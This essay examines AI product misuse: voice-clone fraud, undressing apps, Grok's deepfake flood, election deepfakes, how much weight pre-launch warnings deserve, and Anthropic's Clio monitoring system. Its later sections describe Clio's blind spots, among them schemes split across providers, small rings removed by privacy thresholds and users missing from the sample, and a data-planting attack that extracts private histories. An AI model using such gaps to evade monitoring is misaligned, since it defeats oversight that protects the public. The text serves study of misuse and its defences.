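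VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It takes this as a sign that the findings matter little. But the number would be just as low if a head start had let defenders fix the flaws before attackers found them.

The open-source ledger probably covers less than a third of the programme's verified flaws, which total at least 129,000 according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without telling anyone. Companies that own their code can also repair it faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own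 software.

The head start on Mythos Preview lasted a little over six months, until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, in simulated attacks. Anthropic had predicted that many rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only one rival, but it was released less than five months after that prediction.

Defenders with their own engineers and early access probably used those months well, but many others had no access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, when about 200 organisations had access. In October, the month Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Anthropic widened access for vetted security teams.

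## Warnings that came before launch, and false alarms

Project Glasswing gave defenders a few months' notice of what Mythos Preview could do. The developers of voice cloners, photo editors and face animators had much longer notice of how people might misuse their products, because similar abuse had already happened elsewhere. A *warning signal* is evidence, available before launch, that people wanted to misuse that kind of feature or were already doing so.

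### What outsiders could see

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he sent €220,000 (about $243,000). The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) based its account on information from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. Dark Reading's *Cybercriminals Impersonate Chief Exec's Voice with AI Software* adds that the voice had the boss's slight German accent, and that the fraudsters kept asking for money until the executive grew suspicious.

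The evidence that software produced the voice is thin. Dark Reading wrote that analysts believed software was used, but the investigation was still open. A good mimic can also imitate a slight accent. The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO's voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2 September 2019) was more definite, and reported that the criminals had used commercially available software. The doubt hardly matters for a company planning a voice cloner, because even if a person did the imitation, the case showed that a familiar voice on the telephone could be worth $243,000 to a criminal.

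The warning signs for image editing were stronger. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The programmer withdrew it within days, saying that people were too likely to misuse it, but copies kept circulating and a market for similar services grew. Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 of them in September 2023.

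In August 2025, 15 consumer, privacy and children's groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the FTC to investigate Grok Imagine, which xAI had launched ten days earlier. The tool made pictures and turned them into videos, and its "spicy" setting could produce nudity. The letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), cites a Verge journalist who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first try, without asking for nudity.

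When the groups tested the product on 11 August, it did not offer the spicy setting for real photographs that users uploaded. They warned that xAI could remove this limit "at any moment", which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They correctly saw that much of the risk depended on how Grok handled real people's photographs, but they were wrong about the route, since the flood of deepfakes in January came through edited pictures in X's public replies and not through spicy videos. After the abuse, Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* cited the August letter and asked again for enforcement.

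For coding assistants, the warnings came from criminals' forums. By January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, forum members were showing each other malicious programs they said they had written with it. In July, sellers began advertising chatbots for criminals, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Some of these may have been jailbroken versions of ordinary models, or scams on the buyers, but the sellers evidently expected criminals to pay for help with code.

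### What face-swap developers thought they could prevent

Face swapping was used for abuse before it appeared in harmless products, the reverse of the usual order. In late 2017 Reddit users began exchanging pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. An anonymous user of a forum for these videos posted the first widely available face-swapping program, and other people built open-source projects on it.

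For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people from one of these projects, including developers, moderators and users. The project's leaders foresaw misuse. They had published a statement against it, and a 2019 study had already classified 96% of deepfakes online as pornography made without consent. But the leaders thought they could do very little about the misuse.

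The developers gave several reasons. They had released the program under the GNU General Public License, which lets people use software for any purpose. They had discussed a filter against pornography and a watermark, but expected somebody to "just rip it out again". One leader feared that users would then move to the altered copy, whose community might have no rules. Others thought that stopping work would achieve nothing, since competing programs existed. They could still refuse technical help to anyone making pornography and ban people who asked for it.

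The argument about filters holds for skilled programmers but is weaker for everyone else. One participant said that people who want to make such pornography aren't very interested in how the software works, and thought a built-in restriction would stop many of them. It would at least make it harder for them until somebody shared a version without it. Widder and colleagues also point out that the leaders chose the licence themselves, although by the time of the interviews they could hardly have reversed that choice without the consent of many anonymous contributors.

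Eleven interviews can't represent open-source developers in general, and the researchers chose this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. Participants described a rival whose project page linked to a pornographic site for technical support. The study's most useful idea is probably its distinction between faulty code, which openness helps people find and fix, and harmful use of working code, which openness helps spread.

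### From signal to launch to abuse

| Feature | Earliest signal | Launch | First documented abuse | Signal to launch | Launch to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs voice cloning | Reports of the energy-firm fraud, by September 2019 | 23 January 2023 | Celebrity clips, by 29 January 2023 | 3 years 4 months | 6 days |
| Grok's edit button on X | DeepNude, June 2019 | Late December 2025 | Sexualised pictures, peaking on 2 January 2026 | 6½ years | Days |
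| Deep Nostalgia | Deepfake forums, late 2017 | February 2021 | No well-known fraud | Just over 3 years | None |
| Sora 2 | Deepfake forums, late 2017 | 30 September 2025 | Videos of dead celebrities, October 2025 | Almost 8 years | Days |
| Claude Code | Forum posts, January 2023 | 22 May 2025 | Extortion campaign, reported August 2025 | 2 years 4 months | About 3 months at most |

The warnings came years before the launches, and where abuse followed, it appeared within days or months. The long gaps between warning and launch are weak evidence against developers, because anyone looking for warnings afterwards can choose how far back to search. For example, a 1912 bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent, and counting it as a warning would give a gap of 113 years for xAI.

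An earlier warning can also be about a different kind of abuse from the one that follows. The deepfake forums were a warning about sexual videos of living people, which OpenAI tested for and mostly blocked in Sora 2. They were little help in predicting abusive videos of dead public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr.

More recent and specific signals are a fairer test of a developer. Users were asking Grok to undress people in May 2025, seven months before the button launched, and the 15 groups wrote four and a half months before the launch. About a month before Claude Code's general release, Anthropic described a novice building malware with Claude.

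### Which signals deserve the most weight

The best evidence that a product will be abused is abuse of an earlier version. The developer then knows that its own users want to abuse the product and can, and it has records of how they did it. Grok's users had already given its developer this evidence. A new company has no earlier version to learn from, so ElevenLabs had to rely on what had happened to others.

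The next warning sign is an existing market. If people pay for undressing apps, then either the cost condition is already met for somebody (*pV* exceeds *c + qL*), or the buyers have motives that money doesn't measure. A new product that does the same thing for less, or for free, is likely to attract some of them. A market can't show how many more people would use such a tool if they didn't have to look for a specialist service, and on X they turned out to be the larger group.

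Direct warnings vary too much to be given the same weight. The August letter deserved attention because the groups had tried the product and named the limit that mattered. But it also objected to xAI's training data and to an age check that preselected the birth year 2000. A developer who receives many such letters has to work out which objections to act on.

A drop in the cost *c* is the weakest signal on its own, because almost every release makes something cheaper. It doesn't show whether anyone wants to commit the abuse or whether the cost had been stopping them. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 rested largely on a fall in the cost of writing, and the abuse it feared did not visibly follow.

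This ranking is based on a handful of cases, nearly all of which ended in abuse. A signal that looks strong in these cases might be just as common among features that nobody misused.

### The deepfake election that did not happen

In January 2024, with dozens of countries about to hold elections, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was amplifying it. Narayanan and Kapoor compared this warning with actual cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

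"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" reviewed every use of AI that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. It found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For the other 39, it estimated that similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, such as by hiring an actor or a video editor. In one American collection of election misinformation, "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or by passing off old footage as new, were seven times as common as AI content.

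They argue that the hard part is getting people to watch and believe a false video, not making one, and that those most likely to believe it usually agree with its message already. If a fake video cost $200 to make and $20,000 to show to a million voters (invented figures), software that made it for free would cut the total by only 1%. This is probably why the falling cost of making fakes was a poor guide to election deepfakes but a much better one to sexual images. Someone trying to humiliate a classmate needs to reach only the people who know her, and X showed them the picture automatically.

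Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that WIRED's list may be missing many entries, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, had only 133. No list would include a fake that nobody detected. The magician behind the Biden robocall said he had spent $1 and 20 minutes on it, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. That is less than "a few hundred dollars", and the difference, though trivial for one recording, would add up for someone making a thousand.

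Other researchers dispute what the cases mean. The political scientist Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus" and reinforcing misleading views of candidates, which a study of individual false claims could easily miss. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) rejects explanations based on cost, quality and distribution. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because hidden or defamatory fakes carried legal and reputational risks. That would make *qL*, not *c*, the obstacle in the cost condition. If so, the calm of 2024 depended on those risks, and anonymous fraudsters have much less to lose.

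American political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That implies spending of about $60,000 or less in the 2024 cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the ads. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

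The Republicans lost heavily anyway. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. The party's loss doesn't show that the ads had no effect, since it might have lost by more without them. Still, this was the second American election in a row in which the feared effect did not appear.

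Some people still see election deepfakes as a danger. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories but mostly could not recognise AI-generated media, even their own. This is a serious flaw in the safeguards, but the tests don't show that voters were fooled.

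The warnings about 2024 were only partly a false alarm. The prediction that somebody would imitate a politician's voice came true in January of that year, but there is no good evidence for the prediction that AI would decide elections. A developer of voice cloning software had reason to act on the first and could have ignored the second. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list sexual images made without consent among AI's real dangers, and treat scams as a separate problem.

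### How often a warning is wrong

Nobody keeps a list of the features that people warned about and nobody abused, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. As an invented example of why that rate matters, suppose that companies launch 200 features and people later abuse 10 of them. If people had warned about 9 of those 10, but also about 57 of the other 190, then 57 of the 66 features with warnings would be false alarms.

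| | Later abused | Not abused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before launch | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| No warning | 1 | 133 | 134 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

A product manager sees 66 warnings from outsiders before launch, of which only 9, or about 14%, will prove right. A journalist who investigates afterwards finds those 9 warnings, which covered nine of the ten scandals, and concludes that the companies ignored the obvious.

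A signal that is wrong six times out of seven can still be worth acting on. Suppose each abused feature does $1 million of harm, and a simple safeguard costs $20,000 and prevents half of it. Adding the safeguard to all 66 features costs $1.32 million and prevents $4.5 million of harm from the nine that are abused. The safeguard would break even at about $68,000 per feature. ElevenLabs' card requirement was this kind of safeguard.

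The warnings also help identify where a safeguard is not worth adding, since extending the same one to the remaining 134 features would cost another $2.68 million and prevent only $500,000 of harm.

Developers need better evidence to justify expensive measures than cheap ones. If a long delay costs $500,000 per feature and prevents all the harm, delaying all 66 features costs $33 million and avoids $9 million in harm. But suppose that people had abused earlier versions of 9 of the features, and that 6 of these 9 were among the 10 abused later. Delaying only those 9 costs $4.5 million and avoids $6 million in harm. It is therefore reasonable for a developer to run a cheap check when it receives a vague letter, and to delay a feature only when it has stronger evidence, such as abuse of its own earlier product.

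These sums add up everyone's costs and benefits, but the developer pays for the safeguard while strangers suffer most of the harm. A measure that is clearly worthwhile overall can therefore still lose the company money. Real warnings are also harder to judge than hypothetical ones, because when a developer acts on a correct warning in time, the harm never happens and the warning looks like a false alarm. This may have happened with Deep Nostalgia.

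### Finding uses that nobody listed

One of the ten abused features in the example had no warning. In cases like that, a developer has to notice the abuse after launch, preferably while it is still small.

Anthropic built a system called Clio that lets analysts browse groups of similar conversations without reading the conversations or deciding beforehand what to look for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Other software then groups summaries with similar meanings. Claude gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups under broader headings. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put them under the right broad heading 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

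Clio is best at finding abuse that looks harmless when each conversation is viewed alone. It found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, spread over many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed them. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles hid its activity in a similar way, since each chat looked like ordinary role-play.

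In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. It also ran Clio after the release, because it did not expect its red teaming to have found everything. In the months before that year's American elections, it used Clio to look for election abuse. Most of what it removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that campaigning was a common use, though Anthropic could see only what people did with Claude.

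Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio, which finds patterns across many conversations, is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't reliably identify a user's intent, and if someone splits a scheme between Claude and another company's model, it can't detect the part done with the other model. Because Clio finds abuse only after it has begun, it is too late to protect the victim of a fake nude, though the delay matters little for a spam network.

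Clio's privacy protections make abuse by small groups harder to detect. For ordinary research, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, so that nobody can recognise an individual. This would also remove a small ring of criminals from the results. In safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off this threshold and a final privacy check, and lets a few authorised employees trace results to particular accounts.

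Even the more private version may leak personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in its data. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial target conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring further protections. An outside audit of its more recent work had not identified any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not adequately rule out their kind of attack.

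Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes studies that outside teams ran using the system, now called Anthropic Insights. The teams came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. None of the teams set out to study misuse, but some of the resulting categories revealed it, such as one made up of people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic passes such findings to its safeguards team.

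The studies also showed how monitoring can mislead. Claude sorts the conversations by answering a question about each one, and a badly worded question produces misleading categories. These errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic also left business customers and everyone who reached Claude through its developer API out of the sample. It included Claude Code users only if they had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models, which a careful extortionist would presumably not have done.

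None of this works for a model that people run on their own computers, because the developer never sees the conversations. Outsiders can still watch forums, app shops and public posts, which is how the abuse on X came to light, but they see only what people share. The face-swap project's developers did see some of how their program was used, because users sent in crash logs when it failed. One leader told Widder and colleagues that the logs sometimes showed pornographic uses, and that he tried not to read those parts because he needed the logs to improve the software.
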